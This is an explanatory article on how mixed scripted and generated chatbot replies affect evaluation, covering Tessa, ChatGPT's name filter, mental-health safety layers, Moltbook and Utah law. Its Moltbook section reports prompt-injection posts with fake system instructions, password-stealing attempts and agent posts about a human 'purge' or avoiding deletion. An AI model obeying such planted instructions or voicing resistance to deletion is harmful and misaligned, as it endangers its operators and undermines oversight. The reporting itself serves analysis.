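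Thompson said that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the university researchers had revalidated all its content. If Tessa went back to its script, they could do that by reading it, but a generative component would need sampling or further controls, such as the separate safety layer proposed in *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025). A newer trial for teenagers at Washington University in St. Louis, where Fitzsimmons-Craft works, uses five modules on eating and body image inside Wysa, which the trial's entry on Clinical Trials Finder calls a "rules-based" platform. As with Tessa, the trial's results will apply only while the replies come from the component that was tested.

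### Records that would have revealed the change

NEDA had a published trial and a sincere belief that its chatbot "can't go off script". One of its executives also assured Gizmodo that Tessa "isn't learning as it goes", which is no help, because a language model can generate new sentences without learning anything from the conversation. The following records would have been more useful:

- Cass's change log, with the date on which the question-and-answer feature went live and the products that received it.
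- The contract's terms on upgrades, along with any notice that Cass sent. These would show whether Cass needed permission and whether NEDA could have known.
- A dated inventory of every prepared reply, including those in Cass's own modules, with the names of the people who wrote and approved each one. This would also settle who wrote the line about snacks.
- A message log that gives the source of each reply, either a line in the script or a particular version of a model. It would supply the number of generated answers that the 0.1% figure lacks.
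- A complaints file that states the cause of each bad reply, so that NEDA would have learned from the incident Rauws describes that Tessa was generating text.
- Transcript reviews from after the launch.

In a paper published in January 2022, a month before NEDA launched Tessa, Chan and colleagues recommended regular reviews even for a chatbot that its makers consider finished, because any change can introduce new faults. They had seen this happen in January 2020, when a new reminder message broke the unsubscribe function. They also advised tracking every change.

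With a complete inventory, most of such a review could be automated. A simple program could fill in the user's name, compare each outgoing message with the approved replies and flag any that didn't match. It would have flagged the first generated answer with new wording, even if the advice was sound, but not "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!", which was an approved reply.

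## Products that mix fixed and generated replies

NEDA says it did not know that Tessa had become a mixed system. Many companies build such systems on purpose. A language model writes most replies, and people write a few messages in advance for situations where they don't want to rely on the model.

Fixed text can enter these products at several points. A filter can intercept a message that shows signs of a crisis and answer it with prepared text about helplines, as in the generative version of Woebot. Another filter can read the model's reply and replace it with a notice. A program can also add a prepared sentence to the end of the reply, such as a suggestion to see a doctor. Developers can also store approved answers to common questions, which a retrieval step returns when a new question is similar enough. Users often see the fixed text in the same window as the generated text, with nothing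 to mark the difference.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name David Mayer. Instead, it printed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect when they appeared anywhere in a prompt. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza to the list.

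Ars Technica attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter, a rule in ChatGPT's software that stops the model's output when a listed name appears. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's API or Playground, which developers use to reach the models without the ChatGPT app. According to a report archived in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT also started to answer the question "Who is David Mayer?" before it deleted the text and showed the error, so the model had begun a reply that another component stopped.

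Even a request to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the error. The name appeared only when the model reversed the letters, which suggests that the filter was checking the model's output rather than the user's message.

The reasons for the list are less clear. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica suggests the first name filter may date from then. Turley had publicly complained about an invented accusation of sexual harassment. But Zittrain said he never asked OpenAI to exclude him, and Mark Walters's name caused no error even though he sued OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called such explanations speculation. The Ars Technica reporter replied in Techdirt's comments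 that the filter and its origin in the Hood settlement were known facts.

OpenAI said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer, and it unblocked his name within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that other names still triggered the error.

In The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024), reporters asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write the name. It replied that it wasn't sure and added, "Normally, I can mention any name, including 'David Mayer'". A language model has no information about a filter that runs after it unless its prompt or training text describes the filter.

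### What a fixed notice is evidence of

The error message is evidence about OpenAI, where somebody wrote the sentence and either a person or a tool put the names on a list. It is not evidence that the model was reluctant to discuss David Mayer, and the interrupted replies suggest that it wasn't. The message is also weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because a tool had flagged his name by mistake.

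This matters when evaluators count refusals to estimate a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across many situations. Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests. A filter answers 300 with a fixed notice. The model refuses 630 of the other 700 and complies with 70.

The refusal rate is 93% if the evaluator counts the notices as refusals, and 90% on the requests that reached the model. The test doesn't show how the model would have answered the 300 requests that the filter caught. It might have complied with none or all of them, so its true compliance rate on the full set could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The 93% figure fairly describes the whole product and may be enough for someone who only uses the app, but it could badly mislead a developer who buys access to the same model without the filter.

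Fixed notices can also make a model look too cautious. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. In a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), the error would have counted against the model. Repeating the test a week later would have shown an improvement, although OpenAI may have changed only the filter.

Someone other than the user can also trigger a notice. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name David Mayer in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. In such a case, the user sees a notice after an ordinary request, even though the model hasn't refused it.

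Generative models can also produce safety messages that look like stock text. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four generative models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory, and on 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The models inserted crisis resources into controlled exercises and offered false reassurance. At the highest severity, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, although all four scored nearly perfectly for acknowledging what the patient had said. A panel of language models assigned the scores, so the exact figures are uncertain.

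In those tests, the crisis resources were part of the models' own replies. Suhas and colleagues attribute them to safety training, which would make them a learned habit and good evidence about the models' dispositions. In another product, an identical helpline number might come from a prewritten banner. Evaluators can reliably distinguish the two only if the product's log records which component produced each message.

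### Reading replies and sampling them

Suppose a scripted health chatbot has 200 replies. A reviewer who spends a minute on each can read them all in under three and a half hours. If no reply mentions a drug dose or contains an open slot, the chatbot will never mention a dose to a user.

A reviewer can also find the worst possible reply by reading the list and considering what would happen if each reply went to someone who had just mentioned suicide. If "Great job!" is on the list, the danger exists, and the reviewer can recognize it without finding a message that would trigger that reply.

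A team can't learn from reading a chatbot's script how often the chatbot will choose the wrong reply, as Tessa did with its misplaced praise. The team has to test the rules or classifier that choose replies, and the contents of any slots, with sample messages. Both scripted and generated replies therefore need sampling, but a reviewer who has read the script knows in advance every sentence that a wrong choice could produce.

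With a generative component, the sample has to cover the wording as well. If the component fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations. The true number could be zero, but 3,000 clean tests can't establish that. Lowering the limit to one failure per million would take about three million clean tests. If just one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

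The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester gets 3,000 results by sending 100 prompts 30 times each. If the model always handles a given prompt the same way, only 100 of those tests are independent, and the limit is about 3%.

The tests must also resemble real use, which is harder to arrange for rare situations. In *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 0.15% of test conversations also involved such a crisis, a sample of 3,000 would contain four or five. Even if the product passed all five, that result would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

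A tester who cares about crises therefore needs a separate sample of 3,000 crisis conversations to reach the 0.1% limit. If 1.2 million people each have one such conversation a week, that limit still allows 1,200 bad replies a week. Golden and Aboujaoude also describe a benchmark of five general-purpose models that found rare harmful replies to people in crisis. The benchmark's researchers argue that a safety measure should capture these rare cases, not average performance.

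### A layer with proven rules

Developers can recover some of the advantages of a script by letting a model write freely and having a program check each reply against readable rules. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built such a layer for mental health chatbots. The team drafted four checks, which two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology then corrected and finalised:

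- **Crisis resources.** If the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the American numbers for the suicide and crisis line and the emergency services.
- **Referral.** If the user's problems are at least moderately severe, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- **Medication.** The reply must not give a dose or instructions for a medicine that it names.
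- **Non-reinforcement.** In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or contain a numeric target. Tessa's calorie figures would have broken this rule.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, first answers sixteen questions about the user's message and the chatbot's reply, including whether the user mentions a lethal means and whether the reply names a medicine. For one question, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, a text search replaces the model's answer. Fixed rules then turn the sixteen answers into a verdict, so the same answers always give the same verdict. Depending on the verdict, the program shows the reply unchanged, adds a prepared sentence that recommends professional help, or replaces the reply with a prepared message.

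For example, suppose a user writes that they have started cutting themselves again, and the chatbot answers kindly but gives no number to call. If Llama records the context as self-harm, the first check fails, and the user sees the prepared message instead of the chatbot's answer.

Lyu and colleagues proved seven statements about the rules with Z3, a program that can check whether a logical formula holds for every possible combination of values. One is that a conversation about disordered eating never triggers the requirement for a crisis number unless the user is also in crisis. A clinician had asked for this exception.

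The researchers also used a computer to check every valid combination of facts, much as a person could check a script by reading all of it. The combinations cover four yes-or-no facts about the message, two four-level grades (for distress and for difficulty in functioning), four possible contexts, three permitted combinations of the two facts about crisis resources, and seven other yes-or-no facts about the reply, for a total of 2⁴ × 4² × 4 × 3 × 2⁷ = 393,216. Each combination led to exactly one outcome, and a reply passed only when no check failed.

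None of this proves that the facts are true. Fifteen of the sixteen come from a language model, and Lyu and colleagues could compare only some of them with the clinicians' judgments. The clinicians considered the crisis check relevant to 18 of 94 messages. Llama reported a crisis signal, or could not rule one out, in 15 of those 18, but also in 30 of the other 76. The text search matches numbers without error but doesn't take the surrounding words into account, so a reply that advised against calling 988 would still pass.

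Lyu and colleagues compared the layer with a simpler method, in which the same Llama model received the rules as text and judged each reply directly. The table shows their results on 294 single exchanges between a user and a chatbot.

| Result | Rule layer | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number from a reply that already had one | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms on the crisis check, by the clinicians' labels | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
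| Violations of the crisis check missed | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in a sample of harmless conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Verdicts that changed over three runs with random sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Time per conversation | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |

The first row shows why a rule is appealing. The layer cannot make this mistake, because the text search determines whether the number is there. The judge made it in 55 cases. Yet when the researchers asked the same model the factual question of whether those replies contained a recognised crisis resource, it answered yes for 54 of them. The comparison isn't quite even, because the judge did not have the result of the text search.

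The judge was better in other respects, raising fewer false alarms and blocking far fewer harmless conversations. The layer's verdicts were also slightly less stable under random sampling because the facts changed from run to run, so fixed rules cannot make a product predictable if a language model supplies their input.

The largest problem appeared in a separate test with 500 health questions that sound risky but are mostly harmless. After the researchers revised the rules and reworded the questions they asked Llama about each conversation, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%. Applying the new rules to the facts from Llama's earlier answers changed only one of the 500 outcomes. Most of the increase came from 56 conversations in which Llama, after the rewording, no longer gave a definite answer on whether the user was in acute distress. The layer treats any undecided fact as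 the more dangerous possibility, so it blocked all 56.

The clinicians kept this cautious policy after seeing that it blocked 80 replies. The opposite policy, which ignores undecided facts, would have blocked 24. Sending every conversation with an undecided fact to a person would have required human review of 431 out of 500 conversations. Lyu and colleagues could trace the extra blocking to its cause because the layer records the facts and rules behind each verdict, but they did not test whether outside auditors could use these records to correct errors. They conclude that the layer is not ready for real users.

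Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged. Another 364 received the prepared sentence recommending professional help, which the program adds only when it finds no referral in the chatbot model's own reply. An evaluator who saw only the final text would credit the model with a referral in all 364 conversations.

### A layer that steers the model

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot whose model writes its own reply even in a crisis. Most of the team works for Sword Health, a digital health company. A small classifier labels each new message as safe, self-harm or harm to others, taking the earlier conversation into account. If it detects a risk, a second model checks whether the danger is real or the user is, for instance, exaggerating or describing the past. If the second model confirms the risk, the program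 gives the chatbot's model instructions based on clinical guidelines, and the model writes a reply that is supposed to follow them.

The team tested the design on 662 conversations between chatbots and a language model that played patients, and psychologists rated the results. The layer detected 92% of the conversations that the psychologists considered risky and left 85% of the safe ones alone. It did about as well in long conversations as in short ones. Lyu and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their results don't show what happens when a risk develops over many messages.

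The instructions raised the estimated chance of a proper response to a risk from 63% to 89% with GPT-5-chat, and from 28% to 88% with Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model. The estimates are imprecise, and the improvement for GPT-5-chat could plausibly be as small as 7 percentage points or as large as 50. Ratings for warmth and connection rose slightly with Qwen and did not clearly change with GPT-5-chat.

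These figures can't be ranked against those of Lyu and colleagues, because the two teams used different conversations and measured different things. The design by Areias and colleagues keeps the conversation going in language suited to the user but doesn't guarantee that the reply contains a helpline number. The design by Lyu and colleagues can guarantee the number once the layer has recognised a crisis, but it interrupts many people who don't need the number. A developer could combine the two by giving the model clinical instructions and then using a text search to confirm that the number is in the reply. The combined product would still depend on a language model to notice the crisis.

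### Do generated replies help people more?

Losing control might be acceptable if generated replies helped people more. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, pooled 15 studies published between 2020 and 2025, nine of rule-based chatbots and six of chatbots built on large language models. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean symptoms improved more in the chatbot group than in the comparison group.

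| Symptoms | Rule-based | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |

An effect of 0.27 is small. It means the average person in the chatbot group ended up better off than about 60% of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

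Only the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression is statistically significant. The estimates for language models are higher for both depression and anxiety, but they are not significant because they are based on so few studies. In the direct comparison, language models were ahead by 0.10 for depression, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.75, and by 0.53 for anxiety, with an interval from −0.26 to 1.31. Du and colleagues describe the difference as not practically significant. That is too strong, because intervals this wide are compatible with a large advantage for language models and, for depression, a large advantage for scripts.

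The high figure for anxiety also comes from a mixed group of studies. Three of the five studies tested chatbots that prepared patients for an operation or anaesthesia, or supported breastfeeding mothers. Calming someone before surgery is little evidence that a chatbot can treat an anxiety disorder. The comparison groups also differed, with several language-model trials comparing the chatbot with human staff and several rule-based trials comparing it with no treatment. For depression, rule-based chatbots did better than no treatment, but not clearly better than self-help reading.

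The best evidence for a generative chatbot designed as therapy comes from a trial of Dartmouth College's Therabot with 210 adults. Golden and Aboujaoude report that after four and eight weeks, its users had improved more than people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, as it was in Tessa's trial, and nobody has independently replicated the result yet.

Average symptom scores also don't reveal rare harms. A chatbot could improve the average and still give one user in a thousand dangerous advice. If 200 people used a chatbot in a trial and none came to serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would still be about 1.5%.

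Studies of chatbots built on language models are also less likely to test clinical efficacy. According to a review cited by Suhas and colleagues, 16% did so, compared with half of the studies of rule-based chatbots. A team that replaces a script with a language model loses the ability to read every reply in advance, and nobody has reliably measured the benefit of the change.

Companies are nevertheless moving away from scripts. Golden and Aboujaoude see the closure of Woebot's app in 2025 as a sign of both this shift and uncertainty about regulation. A product can fail commercially for many reasons, so the closure isn't evidence that scripts work less well. But generative chatbots do handle long, emotional or complicated messages better than rule-based ones, which often failed on them. Many people have also stopped waiting for specialised products. In a nationally representative survey from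 late 2025, 19% of American adolescents and young adults said they had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice.

Wysa, another chatbot that began as a rule-based system, now describes itself as combining "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework". Buyers can't tell from this phrase whether the language model writes replies or only interprets what users type, so they don't know whether trials of the rule-based version apply to the current one.

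## Moltbook: copied messages among AI agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Thousands of people run the accounts, and each can set up an agent differently, so nobody can find out which component wrote each message for Moltbook as a whole. A company that sells a chatbot combining scripted and generated replies can find this out for its own product, even if its customers can't.

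An agent here is a program built on a language model that can also act, for example by posting messages or running commands on a computer. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht told his agent to create Moltbook. The site resembles Reddit, except that only agents may post, comment and vote, while humans "are welcome to observe".

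Agents reach the site through OpenClaw, open-source software that *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, at least four hours apart for Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. The operator sets the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. Moltbook supplies another file, SKILL.md, which includes suggestions for posts.

Within days the site had a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, long posts about machine consciousness and a manifesto that called for a "purge" of humans. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Agents in the Wild* that agents "spontaneously develop governance, economies, tribal identities, and organized religion", but they also found that the agents rarely held real conversations.

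### One message in three was a copy

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first 3.5 days, up to the morning of 31 January. Its data contain 6,159 active agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of these messages, and 93.5% of comments received no reply.

The most common text, with 2,623 copies, begins "we are drowning in text". Another 2,050 messages advertised a cryptocurrency with the words "the president has arrived!", and 1,557 began "this hits different". Holtz writes that seven texts account for 16.1% of all messages. But the seven counts he lists add up to 9,639, about 7.5% of the 128,906 posts and comments, and he doesn't explain the difference in his preliminary draft.

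Holtz found the duplicates by hashing, which converts each message into a short code. Identical messages always get the same code, but changing one character normally produces a different one, so the method misses filled templates. If a program posted "Welcome to Moltbook, [name]" to 1,000 newcomers with different names, Holtz would count 1,000 unique messages. His list of seven texts has this problem, since it includes two versions of the same cryptocurrency advertisement.

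To look for near-copies, Holtz sampled pairs of unique messages and measured their Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct words the two messages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For example, "Welcome to Moltbook, Ada" and "Welcome to Moltbook, Max" share three of five words, so they score 0.6. The average score was 0.041, and 0.20% of the sampled pairs scored above 0.5. Holtz concludes that agents copied texts word for word and seldom adapted them.

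These figures are too weak to support that conclusion, because even if many messages were templated, two picked at random would almost always come from different templates. The roughly 85,000 unique messages form about 3.6 billion pairs. If 38,000 of the messages came from 100 templates, each filled in 380 ways, only about 7.2 million pairs, or 0.20%, would share a template. Holtz's result is compatible with nearly half of the "unique" messages being filled templates, but it isn't evidence that they were.

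Grouping similar messages would give a better answer than counting only identical ones. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses SimHash, a hashing method that gives similar texts similar codes. But it reports a duplicate rate of 32.9% of posts for the first 12 days, which again counts only posts with an identical title and body.

### How the same message can appear many times

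A simple script can send canned text without using a language model. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes a clear case from 31 January, a few hours after Holtz's data end. Two accounts, probably run by one operator, flooded the site with a slogan that began "Karma for Karma", posting 4,999 copies in one minute. A language model may have written the slogan, but posting the copies needs only a short program.

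People could also post by hand. According to Li, the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected, and 404 Media reported that anyone could use it to post as any agent. Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. In early February, Moltbook introduced a test that agents must pass before posting, but according to 10a Labs, people can get past it manually or with a language model's help.

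An operator may also tell a language model to post a given text. The model still generates the message token by token, but a person chose the words. Instructions can spread a phrase without fixing the whole message. Holtz estimates that "my human" occurs in about 9.4% of messages and describes it as a cultural norm that seems to have emerged on the site. Li notes that SKILL.md encourages agents to "share something you helped your human with today", so at least part of this norm came from the site's instructions.

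Finally, a language model can get stuck in a loop, because each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. Holtz counted about 81,000 word sequences from one four-word sentence repeated over and over. He calls this a model failure in one place and possible spam in another. A few very long messages could account for most of these sequences. A loop also explains repetition within a message better than it explains identical messages from many accounts.

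These explanations can combine. The comment that begins "this hits different" sounds like a language model's reply, but a model that wrote each reply from scratch would be unlikely to produce 1,557 identical ones. Someone may have generated it once and then reused it as canned text.

For four accounts that Li identified, a script most likely decided where and when to comment while a language model wrote the text. These accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in an early part of the data, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that a program controlled them. Yet their comments were more varied than those of other accounts.

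Holtz acknowledges that he can't verify whether messages came from autonomous agents, humans or simple bots. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, instead treat every participant as an agent driven by a language model, with no humans involved. Their main finding is that agents hardly change in response to feedback or to one another. A script that reposts an advertisement would show the same behaviour, so the finding may partly reflect programs that cannot respond to anything.

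### Trying to separate people from agents

Li tried to separate the accounts by the timing of their posts. An agent that follows OpenClaw's timer should post at regular intervals, while one whose operator prompts it by hand should post irregularly. Li scores each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.16. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 11, 0.3 and 8.4 hours also average four hours but give a score of about 1.2.

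Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classifies as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classifies as human-influenced. The rest fell in between. Another 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on. Regular timing shows only that something is running on a timer, and a script that posted the same advertisement every four hours would count as autonomous. The "Karma for Karma" posts count as human-influenced because their timing was very irregular, although a program almost certainly sent them. The scores may reflect how often people intervene, but they can't show whether a language model wrote the text.

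The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which operators had to log their agents in again. Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, since 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. But elsewhere Li writes that agents on timers resumed before human operators did, and treats this as support too. The shutdown is a weak test if either order counts as confirmation.

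Li also traced six topics that had attracted public attention, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, to their earliest posts. None came from an account with clearly regular timing, and Li concludes that humans drove most of these stories. But Li could classify only four of the six original accounts by timing. Four accounts picked at random from those Li classified would include no regular ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

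Li's other evidence is stronger for some topics than others. Hostility to humans fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, as expected if a few operators had been promoting it. For consciousness, Li relies partly on the first post being too sophisticated for an "untrained system". This is a poor argument because the language models on Moltbook are trained and write such posts easily.

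Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that outsiders can never determine from a single post whether an agent acted on its own, because a private instruction from its operator could have produced the same text at the same time. They allow a partial exception when an agent reacts to a news event faster than a person could write and send an instruction. Even without certainty, some posts are much more likely than others to have a person behind them. An advertisement for a new cryptocurrency, for instance, probably reflects the wishes of someone who owns some.

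Changes to the site's instructions provide evidence about groups of accounts. *Form Without Function* (2026) attributes the volume of posts and spam to those instructions, because both shifted when the instructions changed. It attributes the uniform vocabulary and flattering tone to the underlying models, because these stayed the same after the change. The second inference is weaker, since the operators' own files may also have stayed the same and could explain the vocabulary and tone.

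Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the agents themselves. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents placed on Moltbook with instruction files that the researchers wrote. One file gives its agent "FULL autonomy" and includes the line "Do not wait for human input." This agent acts independently because it was instructed to, so calling it "autonomous" doesn't explain why it posts what it does.

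The same caution applies to eudaemon_0, one of the best-known accounts. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* reported its post "The humans are screenshotting us". *Autoreflection* (2026) found that the account wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days and that 19% of the gaps between them were shorter than a second, which is strong evidence of automation. But the account posted mostly about trust between agents, and its operator was using it to build a security tool for agents.

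### What the agents' statements are evidence of

Safety researchers might study Moltbook to learn whether AI agents are preoccupied with their own existence or hostile to people. They would first need to know where the messages came from, because until then frequent talk of memory and consciousness is weak evidence of either.

Word counts can also mislead. Holtz reports that 68.1% of unique messages contain a word related to identity or the self, but his list includes "think", "feel" and "experience", so "I think this works" would count. "Memory" is also ambiguous. 10a Labs sorted posts with more than 50 comments by topic, and the largest group was about how agents keep information between sessions, which is a practical problem for anyone who runs an agent.

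Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* that words such as "agent" and "model" were among the most frequent, and took this to imply "a high level of self-awareness". But programmers discussing their agents on a forum would use the same words just as often.

Post scores are no better as evidence. Three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data had titles about awakening or autonomy, and each had between about 586,000 and 731,000 points. These scores are unlikely to mean that hundreds of thousands of agents endorsed calls to break free from human control, because the data contain only 27,269 agents and another post included working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system. The three posts' authors were also among the four accounts that Li suspects of belonging to a bot farm, so the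 scores may reflect one person's efforts.

A message such as "I don't want my human to delete me" is useful evidence about a language model only if researchers know which model wrote it and what instructions that model was given. They also have to count all copies of the message as one observation. Two thousand copies could be evidence that a script works well, but researchers would learn no more about the model from them than from the first copy.

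### Harm that doesn't depend on the author

An agent that follows a harmful instruction puts its operator at risk, whether a person, a script or a language model wrote the instruction. OpenClaw can let agents access files and run commands, so a message on Moltbook can affect someone's computer.

10a Labs classified 228,684 posts and judged 18.28% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labeled manipulative, a category that 10a Labs warns may be too broad. The narrower malicious category contained 3,378 posts, about 1.5% of the total, and included attempts to steal passwords or persuade agents to install untrusted software. A security specialist reviewed these posts.

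Copying can spread such messages widely. The operator behind "Karma for Karma" also posted 1,884 messages containing fake system instructions that told agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. Zhang and colleagues found one text about creating cryptocurrency tokens posted 2,411 times under 136 names. Neither study measured how many agents obeyed. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of replies to attack posts as compliant, but an agent can agree in a reply without acting on it.

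How an attacker produces the messages matters more to the people who run the site. Once these operators have identified a harmful text, they can block every exact copy by its hash. If the attacker fills a template with different names or links, the operators need to search for the fixed words around the slots. If a language model writes a new version each time, neither filter is reliable, and the operators have to judge the instructions to agents in each message.

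## Laws that separate scripted from generated output

A law that treats scripted and generated text differently has to define the difference in terms a company can apply to its own product. The Utah Legislature attempted this in House Bill 452, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), which regulates mental health chatbots. Its sponsor, Jefferson Moss, found the idea of a "therapist in your pocket" exciting but worried about sensitive data, advertising and deceptive practices, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*. The bill passed unanimously and took effect on 7 May 2025.

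The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the European Union use different criteria from Utah's, so the same chatbot can be exempt under Utah's law and regulated under another.

### Utah's definition

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer. The system must also generate "non-scripted outputs" that resemble what a person would produce, and people must oversee it only to a "limited" degree or not at all.

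The training requirement excludes ELIZA, whose rules Weizenbaum wrote by hand, but not a trained network restricted to approved responses, like the one in Gmail's Smart Reply. Only the words "non-scripted outputs" separate such a network from one that writes freely, and the law doesn't define them. Canned text and templates with closed slots are clearly scripted. A retrieval system trained to search a large store of old conversations is harder to classify, because it never writes a new sentence, but nobody wrote the stored sentences as a script for the product.

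The law doesn't define "limited" oversight either. A clinician who approves every reply before the user sees it surely provides more than limited oversight, but a supervisor who reads a few transcripts each week might not.

The law counts a product as a mental health chatbot if it meets two conditions. It must use generative AI for conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also present it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. The law exempts technology that only provides "scripted output, such as guided meditations or mindfulness exercises", and technology that only analyses what people write in order to connect them with a human therapist.

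The exemption for scripts matters for designs like CALM, in which a language model interprets the user's message but developers write the replies. Someone could argue that such a product uses generative AI, since its model can generate unscripted text. The exemption protects the supplier against that argument if users receive only scripted output. It may otherwise look redundant, because a product with only scripted output doesn't seem to use generative AI.

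A supplier that adds a single generated answer loses the exemption, because the product no longer provides "only" scripted output. But the law applies only if the product uses generative AI for therapist-like conversation.

In the same session, Utah's legislators also wrote a definition based on how a system works. The Utah Code's *§ 53-25-901* (2025), part of the state's public safety laws, covers technology that creates content from learned patterns "rather than being explicitly programmed with rules". It has no condition about oversight, so a language model still counts as generative AI even if a person approves everything it writes. The wording about non-scripted outputs reappears in the Utah Code's *§ 13-77-101* (2026), in a chapter on consumer transactions.

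### The bill, the code and the duties

The definitions in the bill and the code match, but reading only one of the documents can mislead. The bill's opening summary mentions "rebuttable presumptions" for suppliers with a proper safety policy, which would normally leave the other side to disprove the supplier's case. The bill's operative text instead creates an affirmative defence, which the supplier has to prove. This defence is in *§ 58-60-118* of the Utah Code, among the rules for the mental health professions, so someone who reads only the code's chatbot chapter would miss it.

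The 2026 session seems to have left the chatbot definitions unchanged. The history note to the Utah Code's *§ 13-72a-101* (2025) lists only the original enactment. The chapter uses the basic definition of AI from the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). That definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", and it is broad enough to include many scripted chatbots. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) revised the act but kept this definition.

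The 2026 amendments also created the "joint interpretation agreement", in which a company and the state clarify how a law applies to the company's product. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with up to two extensions. A company that doesn't know whether its output counts as scripted could apply for one.

Several duties depend on the classification. A supplier of a mental health chatbot may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, and may share the health information only in limited cases. The supplier must label advertisements and may not use a person's messages to decide which products to advertise to them. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after any gap of more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

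The chatbot law imposes none of these duties on scripted products, although Moss's concerns apply to them too. The operator of a script like Tessa's could sell what users type. Scripts can also mislead people into thinking they are talking to a human, as ELIZA sometimes did in Jones and Bergen's experiment.

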